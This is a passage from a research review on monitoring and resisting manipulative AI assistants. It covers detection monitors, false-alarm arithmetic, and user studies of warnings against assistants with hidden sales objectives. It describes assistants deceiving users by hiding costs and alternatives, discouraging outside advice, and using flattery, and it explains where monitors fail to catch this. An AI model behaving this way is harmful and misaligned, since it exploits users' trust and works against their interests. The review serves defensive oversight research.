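The settings must also suit the length of the conversation. The competition described in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) set *p* at 0.0078, a value derived from people's long posting histories. With that setting, a warning after Ruth had borrowed would have a penalty of only 0.03.

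Parapar and colleagues prefer latency-weighted F1 to ERDE, which they find hard to interpret. They point out that ERDE's penalty for delay rises to 1 very quickly and that even a perfect system doesn't score 0. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) proposes measuring delay as a percentage of each person's messages instead. But during a live conversation, nobody knows how many messages there will be.

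A fast monitor is easy to build if accuracy doesn't matter. In the 2025 competition, 102 of 909 people were depressed, and several entries flagged nearly everyone almost immediately. Those entries had a perfect speed score of 1.00 and 100% recall, but their precision was 11% and their F1 was 0.20. The best entry had an F1 of 0.85 and a median delay of eight rounds of posts.

### Friendliness before a betrayal

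In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances in private and often break them, so researchers can use it to study friendly messages from people who are about to betray an ally. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues analysed 249 online games containing 145,000 messages in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015). They matched alliances that ended in betrayal with lasting ones of similar length at a similar stage of the game, and used only messages from before the last act of friendship.

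The future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than comparable players in lasting alliances. They also tended to be slightly more polite than their victims, though this could have been chance. The victims talked more about future plans than the betrayers did. As the betrayal approached, the betrayers became even more positive but less polite, and the victims became more polite and made more requests.

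These signals were weak. A program using them was right 57% of the time about whether a round of play, typically nine days long, belonged to an alliance that would end in betrayal, compared with 52% for always giving the more common answer. The program was also poor at picking out the last round before a betrayal, with an F1 score of 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every round. Some of its false alarms were just early, since 39% came within two rounds of the last friendly act.

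Niculae and colleagues say the program did better than the victims, who failed to see the betrayal coming. But a player who expected a betrayal would have stopped helping, so the data don't include the betrayals that people anticipated. Also, nobody asked the players to make predictions.

The study offers some evidence that excessive friendliness can be a warning sign, but the effect is far too small to justify an alert. Friendliness may be an even less useful signal with an assistant. A Diplomacy player may decide to betray an ally halfway through the game, whereas an assistant with a hidden objective in its system prompt has that objective from the first message, so its tone may never change.

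### Grooming chats

Vogt and colleagues reported much better results for grooming. Their program used BERT, a small language model, to classify the latest 50 messages each time a new one arrived. To keep one odd passage from triggering an alert, it warned only when enough of its last ten classifications were suspicious. The best version had 96% recall, 82% precision and a median delay of 18 messages, in chats that averaged about 2,000 messages. Requiring more suspicious classifications raised precision but lowered recall and delayed the warnings.

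The researchers had 497 complete grooming chats but no complete harmless ones, so they measured delay on the complete chats and accuracy on short extracts. About 11% of the extracts came from grooming chats.

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) retested the program on 69 full grooming chats and 11,733 harmless extracts. The program caught all 69, but its precision fell to 21.5%, which implies about 250 false alarms, or roughly 2% of the harmless extracts. When the researchers counted a warning as correct only if it came at a message containing a grooming tactic, precision was 4.7%. Nearly half of the program's warnings in grooming chats came at messages that human labellers had judged innocent, and another 29% came at ordinary exchanges of personal information.

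A warning triggered by an innocent message might still protect a child, but a reviewer who opened the chat would find nothing to act on. The program might also have been responding partly to where the chat came from rather than to grooming, because the grooming chats were between offenders and adult volunteers posing as children, while the harmless ones came from other chat services.

An and colleagues trained their own program on labels for individual messages, rewarding it for early warnings and penalising premature ones. Its precision was 47.5% on the stricter measure, with recall of 98%. It warned slightly later than the older program, though both warned on average within the first fifth of the conversation.

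The harmless chats also included few conversations between people who were close to each other, which Vogt and colleagues warn could cause false alarms in practice. The same gap would be serious in a monitor for assistants, because such a monitor would most easily mistake sincere, intimate conversations for manipulation.

Reading several messages together helps detect rapport-building as well as threats. In *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022), a program's F1 score for recognising rapport-building in grooming chats rose from 61% on single messages to 81% on groups of five.

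### Forecasting when people turn hostile

Other researchers have tried to predict whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack. In *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), people read civil exchanges and predicted which would later turn nasty with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019), Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built a program that updated its forecast as the discussion developed. They stressed that a real conversation can end or turn hostile at any time, so no one can tell in advance how long a program can safely wait before warning.

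Earlier warnings tend to be less accurate. In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) trained a program to warn earlier. This slightly lowered its F1 score on a well-labelled dataset and badly damaged its performance on a poorly labelled one.

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people in online discussions how likely their conversation is to go wrong. In a study of such tools, 62% of users said false alarms were a common issue (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, *Wait! There's a Way Out*, 2026).

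To learn how people avoid false alarms, Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers read Reddit discussions one comment at a time and decide after each comment whether to warn that an attack was coming. In their second round, the volunteers wrongly flagged 15.6% of the discussions that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the best existing program on the same material. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the program's because they also missed more attacks.

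The volunteers raised alerts at a lower average level of tension than the program did, as estimated by the program, so they were not simply waiting for more tension. They seemed to anticipate when an argument would cool down. Tension fell immediately after 24% of their alerts, compared with 61% of the program's.

The researchers therefore added a step to the program. Before raising an alert, it generates ten possible next replies, and it waits if at least eight of them would calm things down. On the full test set, half of which ended in attacks, the change had these effects:

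| | Original program | With the option to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Recall | 76.1% | 68.4% |
| False alarm rate | 34.3% | 26.7% |
| Average notice before an attack | 3.9 comments | 3.8 comments |

A monitor for assistants could use a similar step. After the remark about Ruth's sister, it could check whether an honest assistant could plausibly have made the same remark and then recommended the debt adviser. If so, waiting for the next message would not harm Ruth, because nobody had yet asked her to borrow. Nobody appears to have tested this on friendly manipulation, which lacks the rising tension that these programs detect.

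### Scams that develop over many messages

Research on scam conversations is closer to the problem. Sun and colleagues, who reconstructed conversations from victims' reports, also measured how early a program could warn of the final demand. A version of BERT was best at ranking dangerous turns above safer ones, ordering 83.4% of such pairs correctly. A program given only the number of turns so far ordered 77.6% correctly. The four general-purpose language models, with no training on the task, scored between 63.3% and 69.9%.

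At a false alarm rate of 10%, BERT gave an average of 1.5 turns' warning. The turn counter gave 1.76, and Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest of the language models at ranking, gave 2.03. A program can therefore appear to warn early just because scams tend to reach the demand after a similar number of turns. The false alarms in this test were alerts raised too early in scams, because the dataset contained no honest conversations.

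Two papers from 2026 report faster or more accurate detection in easier conditions. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* tested a program that identifies the type of scam a customer is describing to a customer-service agent. Its accuracy was 56% to 58% on the turn when evidence of a scam first appeared, and rose by 11 to 16 percentage points one turn later. These conditions were easier because customers who ask for help have a reason to volunteer the evidence, which a manipulative assistant has a reason to withhold.

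*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a short running summary of the conversation. The monitor detected every scam in a set of romance frauds that contained no harmless conversations, and it correctly classified 97.8% of 278 varied dialogues. Using the summary worked as well as using the full transcript, at much lower cost. Removing the summary reduced recall and delayed detection. A similar summary could help with a case like Ruth's.

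A test of 278 dialogues is too small to show whether a monitor is ready for a large service. Even if all 278 had been harmless and the monitor had flagged none, its actual false alarm rate could have been about 1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

### When 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative

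Suppose that a service hosts a million conversations, of which 1,000 are manipulative, and that its monitor has 68% recall, about the same as Kim and colleagues' revised program. It flags 680 manipulative conversations. The number of false alarms depends on the other 999,000:

| False alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7%, as in Kim and colleagues' test | 266,733 | 0.3% |
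| 5% | 49,950 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 40% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, nearly 99 in 100 alerts would be wrong. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each alert, checking all the alerts from the million conversations would take almost 1,700 hours. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it would take 56 hours, and two in five alerts would be right.

Lowering a monitor's false-positive rate usually lowers its recall too. If reducing that rate to 0.1% cut recall from 68% to 20%, the monitor would catch 200 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations, and its precision would be 17%.

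Checking after every message makes it harder to keep false alarms low, because one mistake flags the whole conversation. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages could flag up to 3.9% of harmless 40-message conversations, though the real figure would probably be lower because mistakes tend to cluster in the same conversations.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true share probably varies widely between operators. If one app's system prompt led to manipulation in a fifth of its conversations, 77% of the alerts on that app would be correct for the monitor with 68% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. A cluster of alerts from one app is therefore much stronger evidence of manipulation than the same number scattered across a large service.

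### How the evidence adds up

Each cue changes the odds that a conversation is manipulative. If insincere-looking praise appears in 40% of manipulative conversations and 20% of harmless ones, seeing it doubles the odds. When cues are independent, their effects multiply:

new odds = starting odds × effect of cue 1 × effect of cue 2 × …

If 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, the starting odds are 1 to 999. Nine independent cues that each double the odds raise them to 512 to 999, a probability of 34%. A tenth raises them to 1,024 to 999, a probability of just over 50%.

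The request can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that half of manipulative conversations contain a costly recommendation that leaves out the total price and the alternatives, compared with 1% of harmless ones. Such a request multiplies the odds by 50, so only five of the weaker cues are then needed. In Ruth's conversation, the evidence might build up like this:

| Day | Cue | Effect on the odds | Odds so far | Probability |
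|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether she finds it hard to ask family for money | × 2 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 4 | Plays down her sister's advice | × 2 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| 6 | Suggests an eligibility check | × 2 | 8 to 999 | 0.8% |
| 9 | Recommends the loan without its full cost | × 50 | 400 to 999 | 29% |
| 10 | Answers a question about interest with reassurance | × 2 | 800 to 999 | 44% |
| 12 | Says the offer ends tonight | × 2 | 1,600 to 999 | 62% |

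Before the loan recommendation, the conversation is still more than 99% likely to be harmless, despite three suspicious messages. Without those messages, the recommendation would raise the probability of harm to only about 5%. Together, they raise it past 50% on day 12, while Ruth can still refuse.

These multipliers are invented, and real cues are not independent. An honest assistant is more likely to offer sympathy, praise, reassurance and personal questions together when a user is upset, and an assistant whose operator asks for a warm persona will use warm wording in every message. If all ten cues always occurred together, seeing them would only double the odds, leaving the probability at 0.2%. If the first cue doubled the odds and each of the other nine multiplied them by 1.2, the probability would be about 1%, not 51%.

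Cues can also be more informative together than separately. Expressing sympathy about debt and suggesting an expensive loan are both common, but an assistant that uses its sympathy as a reason to take the loan is more suspicious than one that does either alone. A developer should therefore measure how often whole combinations of cues occur in manipulative and sincere conversations, instead of multiplying the scores for each cue. The sincere conversations should include many with distressed users.

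Because the early cues are weak and overlap, a monitor should check lightly at first and strictly when the assistant asks the user to buy, sign or reveal something. The light check could add possible cues to a running summary without alerting anyone. When the request comes, a more capable and expensive monitor could read the summary and check whether the assistant has given the full cost, mentioned alternatives and answered the user's questions. Waiting until then does the user little harm if they have not yet done any of these things.

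This approach also reduces the number of harmless conversations that the strict monitor judges. Suppose only 50,000 of the million conversations contain a significant request, but these include 900 of the 1,000 manipulative ones. With the same 68% recall and 5% false alarm rate, the monitor would catch 612 of those 900 and raise 2,455 false alarms, so precision would rise from 1.3% to 20%. The improvement would be smaller if honest sales conversations triggered more false alarms than ordinary chat, which seems likely.

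Some manipulation has no single request that a monitor can wait for. An assistant that collects personal details one at a time may never ask for anything that looks significant, so a monitor would have to check the accumulated disclosures at intervals. If the operator wants the user's time, the closest equivalent to a request is the user's attempt to leave, to which many companion apps responded by trying to make the user feel guilty or promising one more thing. If an assistant recommends a loan in its first reply, there is no earlier evidence, so the strict check has to rely on that reply and whatever the investigator can learn about the operator.

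## Can users notice it themselves?

In most experiments, the majority of users do not notice that an assistant is steering them. Those who do notice are only partly protected.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. People also tend to regard the person they are talking to as honest.

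About half the statements in such experiments are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines this proportion because it affects the results. Outside the laboratory, most statements are probably true. When lies are rare, people who judge this inaccurately would be wrong in nearly all their accusations, and a monitor's alerts have the same problem. It is therefore reasonable to believe people by default most of the time, but manipulators benefit from this.

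Confidence, age and education say little about how well someone detects lies. Police officers and judges do no better than students.

### Why friendly text gives little away

In a critique of popular advice on reading body language, Levine (2018) notes that people around the world believe liars avoid eye contact. Users can't look for this cue in a text chat. That may matter less than it seems, since Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see the speaker.

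Liars show few reliable signs of lying in any medium. Hartwig and Bond reached this conclusion in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which compared the cues people use to judge lying with the cues that actually accompany lies. Seeming incompetent correlated most strongly with being judged a liar, at 0.59. A language model writes fluently whether or not its advice is honest, so it seldom seems incompetent.

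Spotting lies would also catch only part of the manipulation. Only one of the messages to Ruth contained a plain falsehood, so to catch the rest she would have had to recognize the assistant's goal and notice what the messages left out.

### How many users noticed

Undisclosed promotion is the best-studied case, and it has become a practical concern. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The experiments below concern promotion that the assistant does not disclose.

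| Experiment | Choice | What the researchers asked afterwards | Noticed steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | One of two products | Whether the assistant had tried to influence them | 61% |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, open nudging | An e-book from a large catalogue | Whether they had perceived any bias or promotion | 22.3% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the intent | The same | The same | 14.6% |
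| Sabour and colleagues, hidden objective | One of four products | Nothing about motives | 13.2% |

The highest figure comes from the oldest and simplest test. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) used a GPT-4 shopping assistant and only two products, so participants could easily see which one it favoured. The question itself may also have made participants suspicious. Sabour and colleagues counted only people who raised the matter unprompted, so they may have missed some who noticed but said nothing.

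The e-book experiment was the most realistic. Its 2,012 participants all read e-books regularly and expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had picked one book in five at random as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book by chance. When the assistant only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. This rose to 61.2% when the assistant nudged people towards those books, and fell to 40.7% when it also hid its intent. That was still about twice the chance rate, and fewer than one person in six noticed anything.

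Users mainly had trouble becoming suspicious at all. Those who noticed the open nudging usually knew what the assistant was promoting, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 US adults used an AI assistant to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The assistant was instructed to use a manipulative technique in ten of its 28 messages, and participants could flag any message they found suspicious. Four in five never flagged any of the ten, even though some had read a briefing on the techniques beforehand. Two of the researchers, reading a sample with a codebook, each found manipulation in 45 of 51 messages meant to contain it. The signs were mostly detectable by readers who were looking for them and weren't also doing a task.

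People probably notice manipulation more often than they flag it, because someone can sense a sales pitch and not bother to click. But participants who received no help also rated the presence of manipulation at only 3.5 out of 7, and half of them chose a hotel that the assistant had praised as "a boutique gem" over a cheaper one with better reviews. Both hotels were real, with links that participants could check.

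People seeking advice on personal matters show a similar lack of suspicion. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 US adults sought advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective, such as encouraging risky investments. Those who received no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the assistant was promoting. They also became about 11 points more confident in their own view, and rated their trust in the assistant's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7.

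### What gave the assistant away

Users notice overt pressure more easily than subtle pressure. Participants in a pilot by Smith and colleagues often recognised the manipulation unaided, so the researchers made the assistant subtler for the main experiment. One participant described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

Interviews with 34 frequent users for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) point to more specific clues: unrequested product tips, claims to hold a professional licence, a political slant and time-wasting. The interviewees compared manipulative and neutral replies side by side, which users can't do in everyday conversations. They were all under 30 and many studied computing or design, so other users might notice less.

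None of these clues involves warmth. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people flagged flattering messages only 4% of the time and accepted the accompanying suggestion 77% of the time, the highest rate for any technique. This shows that people rarely treat a compliment as a warning. It doesn't show that the flattery worked, because nobody received the same suggestions without the compliments, and many of the suggestions may have been good ideas.

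### Does noticing help?

Werner and colleagues found that the steering had less effect on people who noticed it but still significantly changed their choices. This comparison isn't randomised, and people who already disliked the favoured product may have been more likely to notice the assistant pushing it. If so, noticing itself protects people even less than it appears to.

In the e-book experiment, learning about the promotion afterwards changed few decisions. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points once they knew. Some may have liked the book. When little is at stake, people can accept that an assistant was promoting a product and still be content with it, but this is less likely if the product is a loan.

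People who suspect the assistant has a hidden motive also rarely say so. Smith and colleagues showed some participants live notices of the assistant's tactics and hidden goals, and classified every message those participants wrote. Fewer than 1 message in 20 challenged the assistant's motives. About six times as many disputed what it said, for example by questioning its logic or explaining why its advice did not fit the participant's life.

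Users who disputed the content tended to shift their beliefs slightly less (correlation -0.13), as did users who expressed doubt or unease (-0.22). Accusing the assistant of having an agenda was not reliably linked to the direction of the shift. Both correlations are weak, and people who were less persuaded to begin with would naturally argue more. Still, users may be able to resist a hidden objective without working out what it is. Ruth, for example, could have turned down the loan just by insisting on an answer about the interest.

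### Knowing that it is an AI

The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' study believed they were texting people, but sometimes suspected that one partner was a machine. Users of an assistant already know it is a machine, but they can't tell from that whose interests it serves. Everyone who talked to the e-book assistant knew it was a chatbot, and most still missed the promotion. A notice saying "You are talking to an AI" would not have alerted them to it.

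In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, the technique people flagged most often, at 14%, was the assistant's claim to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread. They still accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with these claims. Users can recognise that an assistant has no memories of Paris and still not know whether the restaurant it recommends is good.

Knowing that the adviser is a machine might make people less careful. Sabour and colleagues found that participants switched to harmful options more often over purchases than over emotional problems. They suggest that people trust an AI's apparent objectivity about money too much. But most of that gap also appeared with the neutral assistant, so the purchases may have been harder to judge.

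### Who is more exposed

Fraud research has found that victims are often younger, better educated or more financially literate than the stereotype suggests. In complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties report losing money to fraud more often than people in their seventies, although older victims typically lose more. In a 2006 study by the NASD Investor Education Foundation, victims of investment fraud scored higher on financial literacy than other people. Whitty's *Do You Love Me?* (2018) found that romance scam victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women and to be more impulsive than people who had not been scammed.

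These patterns partly reflect whom criminals approach and who reports a loss. A financially literate person is more likely to have savings and to consider investing them, and so comes across more fraudulent investments.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Buchanan and Whitty's *The Online Dating Romance Scam* (2014) found that a tendency to idealise romantic partners distinguished victims more clearly than loneliness did. Lichtenberg and colleagues' *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (2013) found that older Americans who were depressed and had little social support were about three times as likely as others to report fraud. Loneliness may matter more in combination with low mood or a recent loss than as a lasting trait.

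Experiments with assistants have found only weak links between personal traits and susceptibility to manipulation. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful purchase decisions. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also seemed to make more of them, but both results could have been due to chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more followed the assistant's suggestions more often (correlation 0.22) and reported less manipulation (correlation -0.33). They measured trust after the conversation, so a pleasant session could have produced both the trust and the compliance.

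People who were better at spotting false news headlines also flagged more manipulative messages, but they did not follow fewer suggestions. Well-informed users may therefore be better at noticing manipulation than at resisting it.

Vulnerability to manipulation by an assistant may depend more on a person's circumstances than on their character. Ruth is vulnerable because she is short of money and has told the app so. Jiang and colleagues showed that models given a sales goal use such disclosures in their arguments. Almost anyone can become vulnerable in this way through debt, illness or a recent divorce.

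### How useful are the usual warning signs?

Common advice on avoiding scams is to watch for flattery, haste, secrecy and requests for money. The table lists these signs alongside the stages an assistant can go through, and adds two signs that the advice tends to leave out.

| Sign | When it appears | In time to help? | Would an honest assistant do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | While building rapport | Yes | Often |
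| Discouraging a second opinion | While becoming the preferred adviser | Yes | Seldom |
| Asking for secrecy | Usually around the main request | Sometimes | Almost never |
| Request for money | At the main request | Only just | Yes, if it sells something |
| Leaving out the full cost or the alternatives | At the main request | Only just | Sometimes, in a short answer |
| Haste | Usually after the user hesitates | Late | Yes, if the deadline is real |

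Flattery and expressions of concern can appear early enough to serve as warnings, but they are also too common in honest conversations to be reliable signs of manipulation. Kandala, Manchanda and colleagues (2026), who propose *EchoGuard*, a tool for recognising manipulation in relationships, point out that "I'm just worried about you" can be real support or a means of control, depending on the two people's history. A user who distrusted every friendly remark would lose much of the benefit of a supportive assistant and could still be manipulated by a formal one.

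Pressure to act quickly is a much better sign of a scam than of a manipulative assistant. Fiona's scammer demanded money in a sudden crisis, but an assistant has less need to rush a user who will open it again tomorrow. In Sabour and colleagues' study, the assistant given a list of tactics used urgency in only 3% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems.

Requests for money are a weak warning sign of manipulation, since they are ordinary in a shop or banking app, and a manipulative assistant won't make them if its operator wants something other than money.

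Open requests for secrecy are a strong sign of manipulation but are probably rare, because an assistant can keep someone from getting outside advice without asking for silence. Discouraging a second opinion is the most useful sign in the table because the remark about Ruth's sister came five days before the loan offer, though a single instance could still be innocent.

The sign with the best experimental support is how an assistant describes the alternatives to what it is promoting. In the e-book experiment, participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The assistants were nearly always enthusiastic about the sponsored books, so enthusiasm couldn't explain why some participants chose them and others didn't. The assistants chose their tactics as each conversation developed, so the link may not be causal.

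Users will find this sign hard to spot on their own. They can notice a compliment or a deadline by reading the message, but to notice that a cheaper loan is missing, they have to know it exists. People often consult an assistant because they don't know what their options are.

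## What can interrupt it before the user acts?

Users who can't tell that an assistant has left out a cheaper loan need something outside the conversation to point it out, or enough time to find it themselves. In experiments, measures that act during the conversation or at the moment of payment have had the largest effects. Educating users beforehand also helps, but its effect fades.

| When it acts | Measure | What it might do for Ruth |
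|---|---|---|
| Before the product reaches anyone | Legal duties and company rules | Forbid the operator's hidden instruction to sell loans |
| Before the conversation | Fraud education, or a general warning about AI | Teach her that an assistant may have something to sell |
| During the conversation | A notice about tactics or hidden goals | Point out on day 4 that the app is discouraging outside advice |
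| At the request | A pause, a cancel button or a call to someone else | Hold the loan application until she has spoken to her sister |

### Teaching people in advance

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested a short lesson about investment fraud on almost 2,000 US adults. Some watched it as a three-minute video, some read it as text, and the rest received no lesson. It covered five tactics, including false urgency and small favours that create a sense of obligation. Everyone then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a legitimate one.

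Without the lesson, people were slightly more interested in the fraudulent offers than in the legitimate one, with averages of 5.41 and 5.14. Average interest in the fraudulent offers was 3.03 after the text version and 3.21 after the video. Interest in the legitimate offer fell much less, to 4.51 and 4.80. The lesson therefore made people slightly warier of a legitimate offer, but mostly it helped them tell fraudulent offers from legitimate ones.

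Six months later, people who had taken the lesson once were no better at spotting fraud than people who had never taken it. Those who had received a reminder after three months were still better at it, and they were no warier of legitimate offers. The text also seemed to backfire with people with low financial literacy. Six months after reading it, they expected fewer losses from the fraudulent offers than similar people who had read nothing.

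Other trials used inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of manipulation and explains it, so that they resist the real thing better. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a 15-minute phone game in a trial with 3,000 people in India. One lesson covered small requests that lead to larger ones. Players became better at recognising scams than people who watched awareness videos or played an unrelated game, and the improvement lasted at least 21 days. At first they also distrusted some genuine offers, such as cashback and discounts, but this had worn off by the follow-up.

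Robb and Wendel (2021) found that less than five minutes of training improved fraud detection without reducing trust in genuine messages. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) report in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* that anti-fraud lessons even increased trust in digital financial services among small businesses in Nigeria. However, the benefit in Robb and Wendel's study faded and was specific to the medium, such as email or text messages, so practice with scam emails might do little for someone talking to an assistant.

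Warnings may stay effective longer if they are not too specific. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an experiment in which volunteers phoned past fraud victims to warn them about scams, and other callers tried a mock scam on them two or four weeks later. Warnings about the same type of scam produced more outright refusals than warnings about a different type, but only the first kind seemed to lose its effect over time.

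Some training fails. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), neither younger nor older adults got better at telling scam emails from legitimate ones, whether they read about the common signs or practised finding them.

People may also forget what they know when they need it. In a Japanese police survey, 70.7% of scam victims already knew about the method the scammer used. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020) cite this survey in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*. They warned about half of their 162 participants that con artists use white text on a black background to make readers gullible, an effect the researchers had invented. All the participants later saw an advertisement in those colours. The warning made careful readers more suspicious of the advertiser, but had no detectable effect on people who were doing arithmetic while they read. Ruth, who is worrying about how to get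 to work without a car, may be more like the people doing arithmetic.

### Warning people about AI persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning specifically about AI. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their political views. Some first read that people can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. Reading this warning reduced the change in their views by 48%. Telling some of them which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

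People's general trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could have been chance. But the warning may have made people less open to good arguments. One experiment compared a model that used facts with one that appealed to emotion, and the warning's effect did not vary significantly across the conditions tested. Orchinik and Rand leave the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion to future research.

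Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label saying this on 1,500 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The label had no meaningful effect, and 98% to 99% of people recognised the chatbot as AI even without it. Showing another group both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, roughly halved the chatbot's effect on their opinions.

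Warnings may work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot, but did not measurably change how sure they were that they had been right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

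The banner also did not detectably reduce how understood people felt, and the researchers suggest that flattery may work partly through this feeling. Everyone in the study talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the study can't show how much the flattery influenced them. It also doesn't rule out a small benefit from the banner. Still, of the three AI trials, this one comes closest to testing rapport-based manipulation, and its result is the least encouraging.

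### Warnings during the conversation

Smith and colleagues, whose assistant steered people towards harmful choices, also tested DISARM, a tool that explains what the assistant is doing. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure. Users could click the reply to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

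The tool cut the average belief shift by 78%. People also became less inclined to act on the advice, though their opinion of the assistant changed more.

The assistant planned its tactics before each reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan, so it didn't have to detect the tactics itself. When the researchers had a language model label the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with two human readers only slightly more often than chance, though the readers agreed only moderately with each other. No participant used DISARM with an honest assistant, so the experiment can't show how much good advice the tool would lead people to reject.

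*AI Watchdog*, the tool that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested, used a separate language model to detect suspicious messages. When it found one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, then named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider. Some people could dismiss this warning, while others had to write a response before continuing. Two more groups received a briefing before the conversation and no live warnings.

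The table compares these results with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. The first three rows show the average belief shift on a 100-point scale, and the others show how often people followed a manipulative suggestion.

| Experiment | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Label saying the chatbot is AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Label plus the chatbot's instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
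| Smith and colleagues | Live notices about tactics and goals | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Live warnings that users could dismiss | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Live warnings that required a response | 71.7% | 63.0% (not significant) |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Briefing beforehand | 71.7% | About 60% (not significant) |

The *AI Watchdog* experiment had only 30 people in each group, too few to establish that dismissable warnings work better than the other versions. It does show that a warning can help even when the detector makes many mistakes. In the dismissable version, the detector missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 messages meant to be manipulative and flagged about 4 of the other 18. That is a per-message recall of 87%, a precision of 68% and a false alarm rate of 23%. At that false alarm rate, someone talking to an honest assistant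 would see about six warnings in 28 messages.

### Reviewing a pattern over time

Both experiments used a single session, but Ruth's assistant took two weeks. DISARM's summary, laid out like a nutrition label, shows how many replies used a tactic and which goals those replies served. The researchers did not test the summary's effect separately from the rest of the tool. Volunteers using an earlier prototype found a more detailed panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

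EchoGuard, the relationship tool Kandala and colleagues propose, would cover longer periods. Users would record exchanges that worried them and how they felt afterwards. The program would link these records into a network of people, events and emotions, and search it for six patterns, such as guilt induction. It would then show the user a question, such as what a remark implied they owed the other person, instead of accusing anyone.

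Kandala and colleagues describe a planned randomised trial but report no results. The tool also depends on users noticing that something is wrong, and Ruth might have recorded nothing because her assistant was always pleasant. A version for assistants would have to read the chat history itself.

### Slowing down the request

The best evidence on interrupting a payment comes from *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023). In a simulated banking app, UK adults handled three payment requests, one of which was fraudulent. They had a financial incentive to make the genuine payments and refuse the fraudulent one.

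Warnings about possible losses and other people's behaviour reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18%, but no longer had a significant effect when the fraud came third. Another version of the app had prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing the payment, and showed warnings mainly when a payment looked risky. People using it were 81% less likely to fall for the fraud than people using an ordinary app, and 94% less likely when the fraud came third.

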